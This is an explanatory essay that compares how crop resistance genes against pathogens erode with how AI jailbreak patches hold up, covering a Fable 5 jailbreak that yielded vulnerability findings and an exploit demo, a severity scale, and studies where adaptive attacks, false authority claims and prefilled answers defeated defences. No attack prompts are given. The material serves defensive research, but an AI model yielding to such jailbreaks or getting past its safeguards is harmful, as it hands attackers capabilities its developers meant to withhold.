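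The mildew fungus can still adapt somewhat to *mlo* barley. In one experiment, after 37 rounds of asexual reproduction on an *mlo* barley, the fungus formed more colonies and produced more spores per colony. Field samples have also shown some adaptation, though too little so far to matter to farmers. Dreiseitl warns that this could change if breeders put *mlo* into winter barley as well, because the fungus could then reproduce on *mlo* plants all year round. Breeders have not released such varieties, but Brown suspects this is because *mlo* does more harm than good in winter barley, rather than because of the risk Dreiseitl describes.

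Resistance has drawbacks in spring barley too. Early *mlo* varieties developed dead spots on their leaves and yielded less grain, though breeders have since greatly reduced these problems. *mlo* can also make barley more susceptible to Ramularia leaf spot, a fungal disease that can cut yields by up to 40% and has become more important in Europe since the late 1990s. McGrann, Stavrinides and colleagues (2014), in *A trade off between mlo resistance to powdery mildew and increased susceptibility*, tested the offspring of two barley crosses in Germany and Scotland. In the first cross, plants with *mlo* had 35% of their leaf area diseased, compared with 23% for plants without it. In the second, *mlo* made no difference overall, although it increased the disease at the German sites. They suggest that the widespread use of *mlo* may have helped the new disease to emerge.

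Long-lived single genes like these are uncommon, but they show that lasting resistance doesn't require many genes. Barley varieties that combined several mildew detectors still lost their resistance quickly, so the mechanism seems to matter more than the number of genes. Pathogens can usually evade detectors easily, but *Lr34* and *mlo* don't appear to be detectors.

### What escape costs the pathogen

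Some detectors have lasted too. A rival explanation is that resistance lasts when the pathogen can escape it only by losing something useful. The plant pathologist Jan Leach and colleagues have argued that the more a pathogen needs the molecule the plant detects, the harder it is for the pathogen to adapt. They tested this on bacterial blight of rice.

Vera Cruz, Bai and colleagues (2000), in *Predicting durability of a disease resistance gene*, planted nearly identical rice lines that differed in a single resistance gene, *Xa4*, *Xa7* or *Xa10*, at two sites where the disease was always present. They followed the plants and bacteria for three years. Only the line with *Xa7* avoided severe disease. All the bacterial strains could overcome *Xa4*, and the most common family could overcome *Xa10*. Only a few strains in that family could infect plants with *Xa7*. Those strains had evolved to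 overcome *Xa7* in at least four different ways and had become less aggressive in the process. The strains that did the most damage to *Xa7* plants disappeared from the samples after the second year.

Later work explained why the escape harmed the bacterium. Its protein AvrXa7 switches on *SWEET14*, a rice gene that makes a sugar transporter, which helps the bacteria multiply. AvrXa7 also switches on *Xa7*, which triggers the plant's defence. *Xa7, a Small Orphan Gene Harboring Promoter Trap for AvrXa7* compares the two genes to a carrot and a stick. A bacterium that loses AvrXa7 avoids the defence but also loses the benefit of *SWEET14*. By contrast, the protein that triggers *Xa10* proved unimportant to the bacterium, and *Xa10* soon failed in the field.

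The longer record is less tidy. Webb and colleagues kept plots in the Philippines planted for 11 years and measured disease in eight of them. The share of plots with *Xa7* rose from 20% at the start to 60% at the end, so the pressure on the bacterium increased. This was the average percentage of leaf area diseased in the hot season:

| Year | Without *Xa7* | With *Xa7* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
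| 1993 | 32.0 | 0.7 | 47 |
| 1994 | 21.1 | 0.4 | 60 |
| 1995 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 38 |
| 1998 | 26.4 | 1.7 | 16 |
| 1999 | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9 |
| 2002 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 2003 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 2004 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 9 |

*Xa7* plants had less disease throughout, and Webb and colleagues concluded that the gene remained effective. But the ratio, calculated here from their unrounded figures, fell from around 50 to around 10 or less, which looks like the resistance was eroding. By 2004 the whole bacterial population, even in plots without the gene, consisted of strains that could infect *Xa7* plants. Many carried a partly disabled AvrXa7 but were no less aggressive. The original penalty had mostly gone, so it can't fully explain why *Xa7* kept working.

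Webb and colleagues propose that heat was part of the reason. In growth chambers, *Xa7* restricted the disease better at high temperatures, while *Xa3*, *Xa4* and *xa5* became less effective. Blight is worst in the hot season, when *Xa7* is most effective.

Eleven years in experimental plots also don't meet Johnson's definition, which requires wide cultivation. *TAL effectors and the executor R genes* describes breeders as still introducing *Xa7* into their programmes. The more recent *Identification and Genome Sequencing of Novel Virulent Strains of Xanthomonas oryzae* links the return of blight along the Yangtze to LA20, a strain that overcomes *Xa7* and two other genes.

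Evidence from other crops partly supports the idea that resistance lasts longer when escaping it harms the pathogen. In oilseed rape, the fungus that causes blackleg has little need of the protein AvrLm1, and it overcame two genes that detect this protein, one in two years and the other in three. It depends more on another protein, AvrLm4-7, and one of the genes that detect it, *Rlm7*, lasted about eight years before it began to fail. These figures come from *Complex Interactions between Fungal Avirulence Genes and Their Corresponding Plant Resistance Genes*, which also reports that the fungus can escape another of these genes, *Rlm4*, with a single small mutation that leaves AvrLm4-7 largely intact. A pathogen can therefore escape detection easily even when the detected molecule is essential, if a minor change hides that molecule from the plant.

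Rice blast samples collected from American fields over 56 years also provide indirect evidence. *Avirulence genes of Magnaporthe oryzae are a pathogen defense arsenal* reports that one fungal gene, *AVR-Pik*, became rarer 5–10 years after breeders deployed the matching resistance gene widely, and has since become more common as that resistance gene has declined. A gene that returns once plants stop detecting it is probably useful to the fungus, although strains arriving from elsewhere could produce the same pattern.

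Resistance can last because a way past it is hard to evolve or because getting past it weakens the pathogen. Mildew seems to have no good way past *mlo*. The blight bacterium evolved several ways past *Xa7* within three years, but they weakened the bacterium. Once one strain has evolved a difficult escape, its descendants inherit it and don't have to evolve it again. If the escape weakens the pathogen, though, every descendant is weakened too until further mutations reduce the effect.

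### Some pathogens adapt faster than others

McDonald and Linde argue that much of the difference in durability comes from the pathogen's capacity to evolve. They give each pathogen points for four traits: how far its spores or other offspring travel, whether it mates as well as copying itself, how large its populations are, and how fast it mutates. Totals range from 4 to 11. Powdery mildew of wheat and barley scores 10, and in their records it overcame resistance genes in four to six years on average. The soil fungus that causes Fusarium wilt in tomatoes scores 4, and resistance to it lasted more than 15 years.

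The framework did less well across 34 combinations of crop and pathogen. A perfect match between predicted and observed risk would give a rank correlation of 1. The correlation for mutation was 0.36. Spread and population size each had a correlation of 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few cases. The correlation for mating was −0.32, the opposite direction from what the framework predicted. Mutation and spread combined gave 0.35, which rose to 0.46 after McDonald and Linde removed one outlier, a root-feeding worm that people may carry on machinery.

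Even 0.46 leaves most of the variation unexplained. McDonald and Linde chose the combination and removed the outlier after seeing the data, which tends to make a result look stronger than it is. Their averages also excluded resistance genes that were still effective, so the test only compared how quickly resistance failed in the cases where it did. They called the test preliminary and asked for many more examples.

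Individual comparisons are more convincing than the correlations. The wheat gene *Lr13*, which protects against leaf rust, failed within a few years in North America, South America, Europe and South Africa, but stayed effective for more than 20 years in Australia. Since the gene was the same, the difference must lie in the fungus or the conditions. McDonald and Linde point out that Australia has fewer races of leaf rust than Canada, perhaps because only a few strains reached the country.

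The framework has exceptions too. It ranks barley mildew among the most dangerous pathogens, yet *mlo* has held against it for decades. It ranks the bacterium that causes spot disease in tomatoes and peppers as a moderate risk, because the bacterium cannot mate and usually spreads only short distances. Yet the bacterium often defeats a resistance gene within one season. Some of the molecules that plants detect are encoded on small loops of DNA that it can lose. The test did not include viruses, and several single genes in pepper and potato have given durable protection against them.

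Later experience with barley yellow mosaic virus fits the argument about spread. The virus lives in the soil and moves slowly from field to field. Brown notes that it has overcome single resistance genes, but that the new strains spread slowly enough to give breeders time to introduce replacements.

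## What happens after a jailbreak is patched, and can patching keep up?

Barley breeders could cope with a virus that kept overcoming their resistance genes because its new strains spread slowly enough for them to breed replacement varieties. AI developers might manage something similar with jailbreaks. They can train a new classifier within weeks, whereas a new wheat variety takes about ten years. If they patched every jailbreak soon after it appeared, the narrowness of each patch might not matter much. But a jailbreak posted online can reach attackers everywhere on the same day.

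### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

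The jailbreak claim that Anthropic disputed to SecurityWeek came shortly after the launch, but a finding by Amazon researchers had much larger consequences. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on both models on Friday 12 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the White House sent its letter at about 5:30 p.m. and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The controls applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

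Anthropic then tested whether the technique gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. It reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the finding, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

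It still trained a new classifier, which government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested. The Miami Herald reports that they approved the new safeguards before the controls ended. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The public had been able to use it for three days before losing access for about two and a half weeks.

The new classifier's block rate of over 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so it has the same weakness as any result on a static attack set. Even at that rate, a persistent attacker could get through. If the classifier let through exactly 1% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 69 times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, repeated attempts are probably far from independent, and staff who review past usage can find them. Anthropic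 adds that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic aimed the classifier at the behaviour in the report rather than at certain wording, so a reworded prompt that still gets the model to look for vulnerabilities should, in principle, still trigger it. But programmers often ask for help with flaws in their code, so the classifier's extra false positives fall on routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement did not say how many there were. A filter for the exact wording would have interrupted fewer programmers but been easier to evade.

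### How Anthropic grades jailbreaks

Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor, a word it uses fairly precisely. Its cybersecurity classifiers sort requests into four categories. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which security professionals also do. Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other available models can find. Benign uses include debugging and fixing known flaws.

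The classifiers also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones on purpose, because a classifier that blocks only clearly dangerous requests will miss some dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak only gets through requests that the classifiers would have blocked as a precaution. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, are more serious, as are universal jailbreaks. By the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and considered all the reported jailbreaks minor.

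These terms describe what an attack unlocks, not how much a patch covers. A developer can respond to a universal jailbreak with a narrow patch that blocks only that technique.

After the episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores four things:

| Criterion | What earns a high score |
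|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond their existing tools, enough to speed up even experts |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Someone who has the technique needs little effort or skill to turn it into an attack |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level but never lower it. For example, they can raise it if one output is very dangerous, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other unfixed ones.

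A finding with no capability gain is rated level 0, regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had led a model to Log4Shell before anyone else could find it, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. By this rule, the finding that took Fable 5 offline would probably rate at or near the bottom of the scale.

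The government may have disagreed, and there is a reasonable argument for that view. The scale measures what a technique unlocks now, but a technique that gets slightly past a classifier could be a starting point for one that gets much further. Outsiders had no good way to know how much further Amazon's technique could go. Anthropic also wrote the scale after the dispute, so the scale can hardly settle it.

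Ratings can change quickly too. If somebody posts a confidential jailbreak, its discoverability score jumps from zero to the maximum. More slowly, capability gain falls as other models catch up. The scale is mainly for deciding what to fix first. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying stopgap measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock, and it invites outside researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

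### Fable after the patch

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an outside test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 that used four families of automated attack. The attacks covered 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories and produced hundreds of thousands of attempts. Three AI models judged every apparent success by majority vote. Both Claude models resisted most of the attacks, but the remaining weaknesses were larger than the overall averages suggested. An average success rate can be low even when one family of attacks, or one category of harm, accounts for most of the successes.

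That study dates from June, so it presumably tested Fable 5 without the new classifier. The FAR.AI comparison, published four weeks after the redeployment, is more useful for judging the patched model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attempt to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far easier to jailbreak. This is good evidence that Fable 5 was hard to jailbreak in July, but it doesn't show how much the June patch contributed, because nobody ran the same test before and after.

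Anthropic has also loosened some safeguards. On 7 August it changed the biology classifier, and it reports that biology-related requests switched to the weaker model about 85% less often in its tests. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak, and describes a wider safety margin with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

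Normally a wider margin means more false positives, so the classifiers must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If each new jailbreak made a developer block a little more, and nothing offset this, the model would gradually become useless for ordinary work. Fable 5.1 suggests that a developer can recover some of that lost usefulness. Some organisations still need capabilities that Fable is meant to withhold. Fable 5.2 was released on 9 November, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes expanded programmes through which cybersecurity and biomedical organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos.

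### New versions can lose old resistance

A patch can stop working because of the developer's own updates as well as new attacks. A wheat variety stays much the same from year to year while the fungus changes, but AI companies replace their models every few months, and a new model may resist a jailbreak less well than its predecessor even if attackers have learned nothing new.

OpenAI has reported several such setbacks. In December 2025 it tested its new GPT-5.2 models on StrongREJECT, a standard collection of known jailbreaks. Most of the collection had become too easy to be useful, so OpenAI removed the examples that all its models, even the older GPT-4o, handled safely every time. On the remaining examples, the "thinking" version of GPT-5.2 did better than its predecessor, but the "instant" version did worse. Errors by the automated grader explained part of the drop, but the rest seemed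 to be a real decline on some requests for help with illegal activity.

In 2026 OpenAI made a large gain against jailbreaks and then lost some of it. For GPT-5.6 it had concentrated on the filters around the model, including better coverage of universal jailbreaks that its automated testing had found. For GPT-6 Astra it worked more on the model itself. OpenAI reports that on its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. It also reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that a new model hasn't become vulnerable to them again.

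GPT-6.2 followed in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), including the company's admission that jailbreak resistance had regressed. OpenAI adjusted how both new models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz credits the company for reporting this plainly but notes that the change only partly mitigated the problem.

An outside group, SecureBio, found a related problem before the release, when it had access to several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of requests for help with evading screening. An early variant with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused these requests, although the corresponding version of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after getting access,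 and received updated versions on 6 November. OpenAI's updated variant refused every request in the benchmark.

With all its safeguards on, the model refused every request in the benchmark both before and after the repair, so anyone testing the finished product would have seen nothing wrong. *Yr15* hid gaps in wheat's other resistance in the same way. Switching off the classifiers is like testing a plant without its major gene, and is much easier to do in software. The quick repair is encouraging, but the perfect score afterwards comes from the same benchmark that revealed the fault, so it's unclear how far the improvement extends to other requests.

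Some developers don't seem to fix even public jailbreaks. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It refused all their harmful requests when they asked directly. They then tried three kinds of attack:

| Kind of attack | Share of harmful requests that worked | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
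| Public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model | 100% | 15 minutes |
| False claim of special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Prefilled start to the model's answer | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The public jailbreak had circulated on social media when DeepSeek-V3.2 was current, and it worked unchanged on the new model. This is like a breeder releasing a crop variety that the local fungus can already infect. The jailbreak also left the model's ability in biology, chemistry and coding nearly intact.

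Struppek and colleagues ran their attacks through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a filter. It could also have trained the new model against the jailbreak, which was already public. It seems either not to have tried or not to have succeeded. The researchers stress that nobody can patch an open model after release, because people keep their own copies. That is true of the copies, but it doesn't explain a result from DeepSeek's own service.

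The times in the table also give a rough idea of how much a narrow patch would have helped. If DeepSeek had blocked only the public jailbreak, an attacker with the same skills could have moved to the next method in another half hour. Blocking that one too would have raised the time to two and a half hours. Each patch removes the quickest remaining attack, so its value depends on how long the next one takes.

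### Expert hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has directly measured how long it takes to find a new jailbreak by having experts attack a model's current safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and over 7 hours on the second, about forty times as long.

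The expert spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a weakness that was already public, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second model. So part of the increase may have come from patching known jailbreaks, which would force an attacker to invent a new one. AISI links the wider progress to several changes that companies made around the same time, including new safety training, extra monitoring during conversations, and more effort to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes. AISI also doesn't name the two models, which may come from different companies, so the figures may not show one developer improving its own defences.

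Seven hours is still less than one working day. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, and notes that a model that complies with a request may still give an inaccurate answer. Jailbreaks took longer to find against the better safeguards, but once the experts had found them, the two attacks worked about equally well.

The improvement was also uneven. AISI found that a model could take much longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. Some monitoring systems cover only one category of harm, and AISI suggests that a category is easier to defend when it has few legitimate uses. This helps to explain why the Fable 5 patch was awkward, since people have far more innocent reasons to look for software vulnerabilities than to ask for help with a biological weapon.

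More capable models aren't automatically more resistant to attacks. When AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. A company's work on its defences seems to matter much more, so a company that stops patching can't count on its next model being more secure just because it is more capable.

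### How quickly do patches have to arrive?

Suppose that new public jailbreaks turn up at random, on average once every *D* days, and that each works for *T* days before the developer blocks it. The share of the time when at least one of them works is:

exposed share = 1 − *e*^(−*T*/*D*)

where *e* is about 2.718. With some invented values, this gives:

| How long each jailbreak works | One new jailbreak every four weeks | One new jailbreak every week |
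|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4% | 13% |
| 1 week | 22% | 63% |
| 4 weeks | 63% | 98% |

Fast patching shortens *T*, and broad robustness lengthens *D*. Only the ratio of *T* to *D* matters, so patching twice as fast has the same benefit as making the model twice as hard to jailbreak.

The same reasoning applies to crops. Spring barley breeders introduced a new mildew resistance gene about every three years, but the fungus sometimes overcame one in only two, so the breeders were often behind. Brown's view that slowly eroding resistance can be good enough is also about how fast resistance erodes relative to how fast breeders can replace it.

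For AI, *T* starts when the first attacker can use the jailbreak, and the developer may not hear about it until much later. Fable 5 was an unusually favourable case because Amazon's researchers reported what they had found. Anthropic then needed about two and a half weeks to get a repair approved and running, with the model switched off in the meantime. It is unclear how much of that time went on training the classifier and how much on negotiating with the government. Few companies would withdraw a product for that long over a jailbreak they considered minor, so in most cases the old version would stay in use while they worked on a repair.

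The amount of exposure that is tolerable depends on the harm. If the worry is that thousands of people will use a jailbreak for petty crime, reducing the exposed share from 63% to 4% prevents most of the damage. But someone planning a biological attack may need a working jailbreak for only one afternoon, and can wait until one is available. For harms like that, a short *T* helps much less than a long *D*.

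A patch may also need to work for only a limited time. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, which gives others time to prepare. It estimated in late 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Once there is an open model with the same dangerous ability and a public jailbreak that always works on it, attackers have little reason to struggle with the closed model, so a patch that lasts longer than that may be no more useful.

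The formula's most doubtful assumption is that *D* is fixed. If every patch also made the next jailbreak harder to find, *D* would grow and the developer would gradually pull ahead, but *D* would stay the same if patches taught the model nothing general. Laboratory tests of training against known attacks provide some evidence about which happens.

### Two tests of fast patching

Researchers began to study fast patching as a strategy in 2024. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers stop aiming for a perfect defence and instead learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They built a benchmark to measure how well this works, in which the defender sees a few successful attacks of each type. The defender uses a language model to write many similar attacks, a step they call proliferation, and then updates the safeguards with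 this larger collection.

They compared five ways of doing the update. The best was further training a classifier that reads incoming requests. After the classifier had seen just one example of each type of jailbreak, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kind and more than 15 on attacks that differed more from the examples. If half of all attempts had worked before the update, at most about 0.2% of the similar ones and 3% of the different ones would work after it.

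Both are large improvements from a single example, and they show that a patch can cover more than the exact prompt it was made for. But the benefit was about sixteen times smaller for the attacks that had changed. The researchers also chose those variations in advance, whereas an attacker would look for the ones that the updated classifier handled worst.

The benchmark also assumes that someone gives the defender an example. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how to notice new jailbreaks among ordinary traffic. They assembled ten months of dated, real conversations between users and AI models, including both harmless requests and jailbreak attempts. This let them train a detector on early messages and test it on later ones.

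In one study, a jailbreak detector that was trained only once got worse as jailbreaks changed. Retraining it every week cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with both versions set to block 0.1% of harmless requests. If a service received a million messages, including 1,000 jailbreak attempts, the detector without retraining would miss 40 of the attempts and the retrained one would miss three. Either version would also block about 1,000 harmless messages, so roughly half of the messages it blocked would be harmless.

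The weekly retraining needed no new human work, because the detector was trained on its own classifications of the latest messages. This can work when jailbreaks change gradually. The detector recognises this week's version because it resembles last week's, then learns its new features in time for the next. But it may classify a jailbreak unlike any earlier one as harmless, and it then trains on that error.

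Piet and colleagues tried to cover this with a second method, which checks whether a prompt makes models answer requests already known to be harmful, regardless of what the prompt looks like. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, many more than the retrained detector, but caught some unfamiliar ones that the detector had overlooked.

The users in those ten months were not trying to get past these detectors, because Piet and colleagues only trained the detectors afterwards, on the stored conversations. Jailbreaks changed for other reasons, such as fashion or updates to the models. The barley gene *Mlp* also did well in tests until farmers started to grow it.

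A low average miss rate can hide a serious weakness for the same reason. Suppose the three missed jailbreaks in the example above all used one obscure technique that the detector never catches. As long as hardly anyone uses it, the detector misses only 0.3% of attempts. If everyone whose usual method has stopped working switches to it, the detector will miss all their attempts, even though it hasn't changed. How fast people switch determines whether a weekly update would come in time, and the users recorded in *JailbreaksOverTime* had no such detector forcing them to switch.

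## Does training against known attacks protect against new ones?

Researchers have trained models against some attacks and then tried others to see whether the protection generalizes. The results range from complete failure to almost complete protection. Much of the difference comes from how researchers choose the training attacks and how hard testers then look for new ones.

### The average attack and the worst attack

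Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model behaves badly. L(θ, x, a) is the loss when the model receives a forbidden request x under attack a, where an attack is a way of rewording or packaging the request. E[…] is an average over requests.

A developer with a fixed list of attacks looks for parameters that make the average loss over the list as small as possible:

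min over θ of E[average over listed a of L(θ, x, a)]

Robust optimisation replaces that average with a maximum:

min over θ of E[max over a in A of L(θ, x, a)]

A is the attack space, the set of attacks searched during training. For each request, the inner part of the formula finds the attack in A that does the most damage to the current model. The outer part changes the parameters to reduce that damage. A different attack may then be the most damaging, so the two steps repeat.

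If the loss is 1 when an attack gets a harmful answer and 0 when it fails, the first formula minimises the average attack success rate over the list. The second minimises the share of requests for which at least one attack in A works, which is closer to what matters to an attacker, who needs only one attack to work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can choose between two defences. The table gives the share of forbidden requests on which each kind of attack works:

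| | Role-play | Translation | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence P | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Defence Q | 5% | 5% | 10% |

If the developer's list contains only role-play and translation, fixed-set training selects P, whose average attack success rate on that list is 0%. Robust optimisation over all three attacks selects Q, because at least one attack works on 90% of requests under P but on no more than 20% under Q. If A contains only role-play and translation, though, robust optimisation also selects P, because taking the maximum doesn't help against a cipher that was left out of training.

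If robust optimisation reduces the worst-case loss over a set of attacks A to some value, no attacker limited to A can cause a higher average loss. This limit doesn't apply to attacks outside A, and it holds inside A only if the search during training found the worst attacks.

In image recognition, researchers often define the set of attacks, A, as all pixel changes below a certain size, which simple algorithms can search well. Nasr and colleagues point out that training on image attacks computed in advance failed quickly against adaptive attackers. Robust optimisation gave meaningful protection, but only within the attack space used in training. Language is harder because A would have to include every prompt somebody could type. Small changes in wording can also alter a model's response unpredictably, so no known algorithm reliably finds the worst prompt.

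Both formulas also leave out harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on either, so developers add a penalty for being unhelpful.

### Twelve defences and attackers who adapted

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, and chose the attack they expected to work best against each. One attack method used a language model to propose and refine prompts over many attempts. Another trained a language model through reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that come closer to success. They also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

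The automated attackers could always see what the system did, and for some defences they also saw numerical scores, such as a filter's confidence that a text was malicious. Only one test used the model's internal parameters. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it took.

Most of the twelve defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but most had rates above 90% against the adaptive attacks. Three of the twelve relied on training against known attacks. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful requests, failed on every request in a standard forbidden set. StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, failed in every case tested. MetaSecAlign, also for prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on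 a static attack set, but the adaptive search succeeded in 96% of scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues also ran the static attack themselves, which gives a fairer comparison:

| System | Static attack, share of scenarios | Adaptive search, share of scenarios | Median attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no added defence | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| The same model with MetaSecAlign training | 5% | 96% | 37 |
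| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| The same model behind the PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The last column leaves out scenarios in which the search failed after 800 attempts. MetaSecAlign's training eliminated six sevenths of the successful static attacks, but the adaptive attacker needed only about 23 more attempts, which a computer can make in minutes. A developer who saw only the first column would have greatly overestimated the training's benefit.

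GPT-5 Mini had no added defence, yet the search needed more attempts against it than against either defended system. Whatever OpenAI did in training seems to have protected the model better than the added defences protected the other two. GPT-5 Mini still failed in three quarters of scenarios, although it had blocked every static attack.

Filters did little better than training. When protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the four, including Google's commercial Model Armor, let through over 90% of adaptive attacks. PIGuard was the most resistant, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. Many successful attacks looked like routine instructions, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many genuine instructions.

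Keeping part of a defence secret helped somewhat. A defence called MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute task to check whether the suspicious text still controls the model. When MELON was used with Llama 3.3, the attack search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without details of how MELON worked, and in 95% with them.

People were the strongest attackers. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them may have tried a scenario that the search attempted once. Among those who attempted all 29, the most successful person succeeded in 75%. Individual submissions usually failed, and for some models fewer than one in a hundred worked, so attackers can succeed in every scenario even when the success rate per attempt is very low.

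These results are strong evidence against the defences as published, but weaker evidence about training in general, because all three trained defences might have had other faults. For example, MetaSecAlign was trained on simple exchanges without tools, while Nasr and colleagues tested it on tasks where the model sent messages and changed files.

### Training on three kinds of attack and testing on nine

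*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer to new attacks. Its defence leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. It selects a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text, and learns to strengthen or weaken each one's output depending on the prompt.

Researchers trained the defence on as few as 30 examples, half of them harmless. The harmful half contained equal numbers of plain forbidden requests, human-written jailbreaks, and prompts with a string of text optimised by an algorithm called GCG. They then tested five models on these three kinds of attack and six others. On average, the undefended models failed to reject 29% of the harmful prompts. With the defence, they failed to reject about 3% after 30 training examples and about 1% after 120.

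But five of the six new kinds of attack were close relatives of GCG, because they also use the model's internal calculations to optimise strings of text. The sixth, PAIR, instead has a language model rewrite the request in ordinary prose, look at the answer and try again. After 30 training examples, the share of PAIR prompts that worked on OpenChat fell from 70% to 18%. For GCG's five relatives, it was 3–9%. The defence therefore transferred substantially to PAIR, but less than it did to the attacks that were more like GCG.

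Jailbreaks written by people succeeded even more often on OpenChat, at 26%, although the training had included five of them. Training on 20 of them cut the rate to 6%. Whether a defence was trained on a type of attack is therefore a weak guide to how well it blocks that type. Human-written jailbreaks vary so much that five examples cover only a small part of the category, while a few GCG strings seem to represent a whole family of similar algorithms.

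The prompts in this test were not adapted to the defence, so Obidov and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which GCG and PAIR attacked the defended models directly. On average, the attacks succeeded on 41% of requests without the defence and 15% with it. The benefit varied widely between models. PAIR's success rate fell only from 29% to 22% on Llama 3.1, but from 53% to 8% on Vicuna.

Training for the defence in this experiment used only plain forbidden requests and harmless ones, with no jailbreaks. Its resistance probably came from making the model respond more strongly to harmful content, however the prompt presented it, since it can't have come from recognising the attacks. But GCG and PAIR are general-purpose algorithms, and Nasr and colleagues criticise other researchers for relying on such algorithms without adapting them to the defence. A more determined attacker would probably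 have done better than 15%.

The same study shows that a model can resist new attacks because it can hardly do anything, which could be mistaken for transfer. After ordinary retraining of all their parameters with 30 examples, models rejected 96% of attacks, almost as many as with AttentionSwitch. But they gave a helpful answer to only 25% of harmless requests, and most did no better than guessing on a multiple-choice exam. With AttentionSwitch, the models still answered 98% of harmless requests, though they wrongly refused somewhat more of those that merely sounded dangerous.

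### Teaching a model to ignore the disguise

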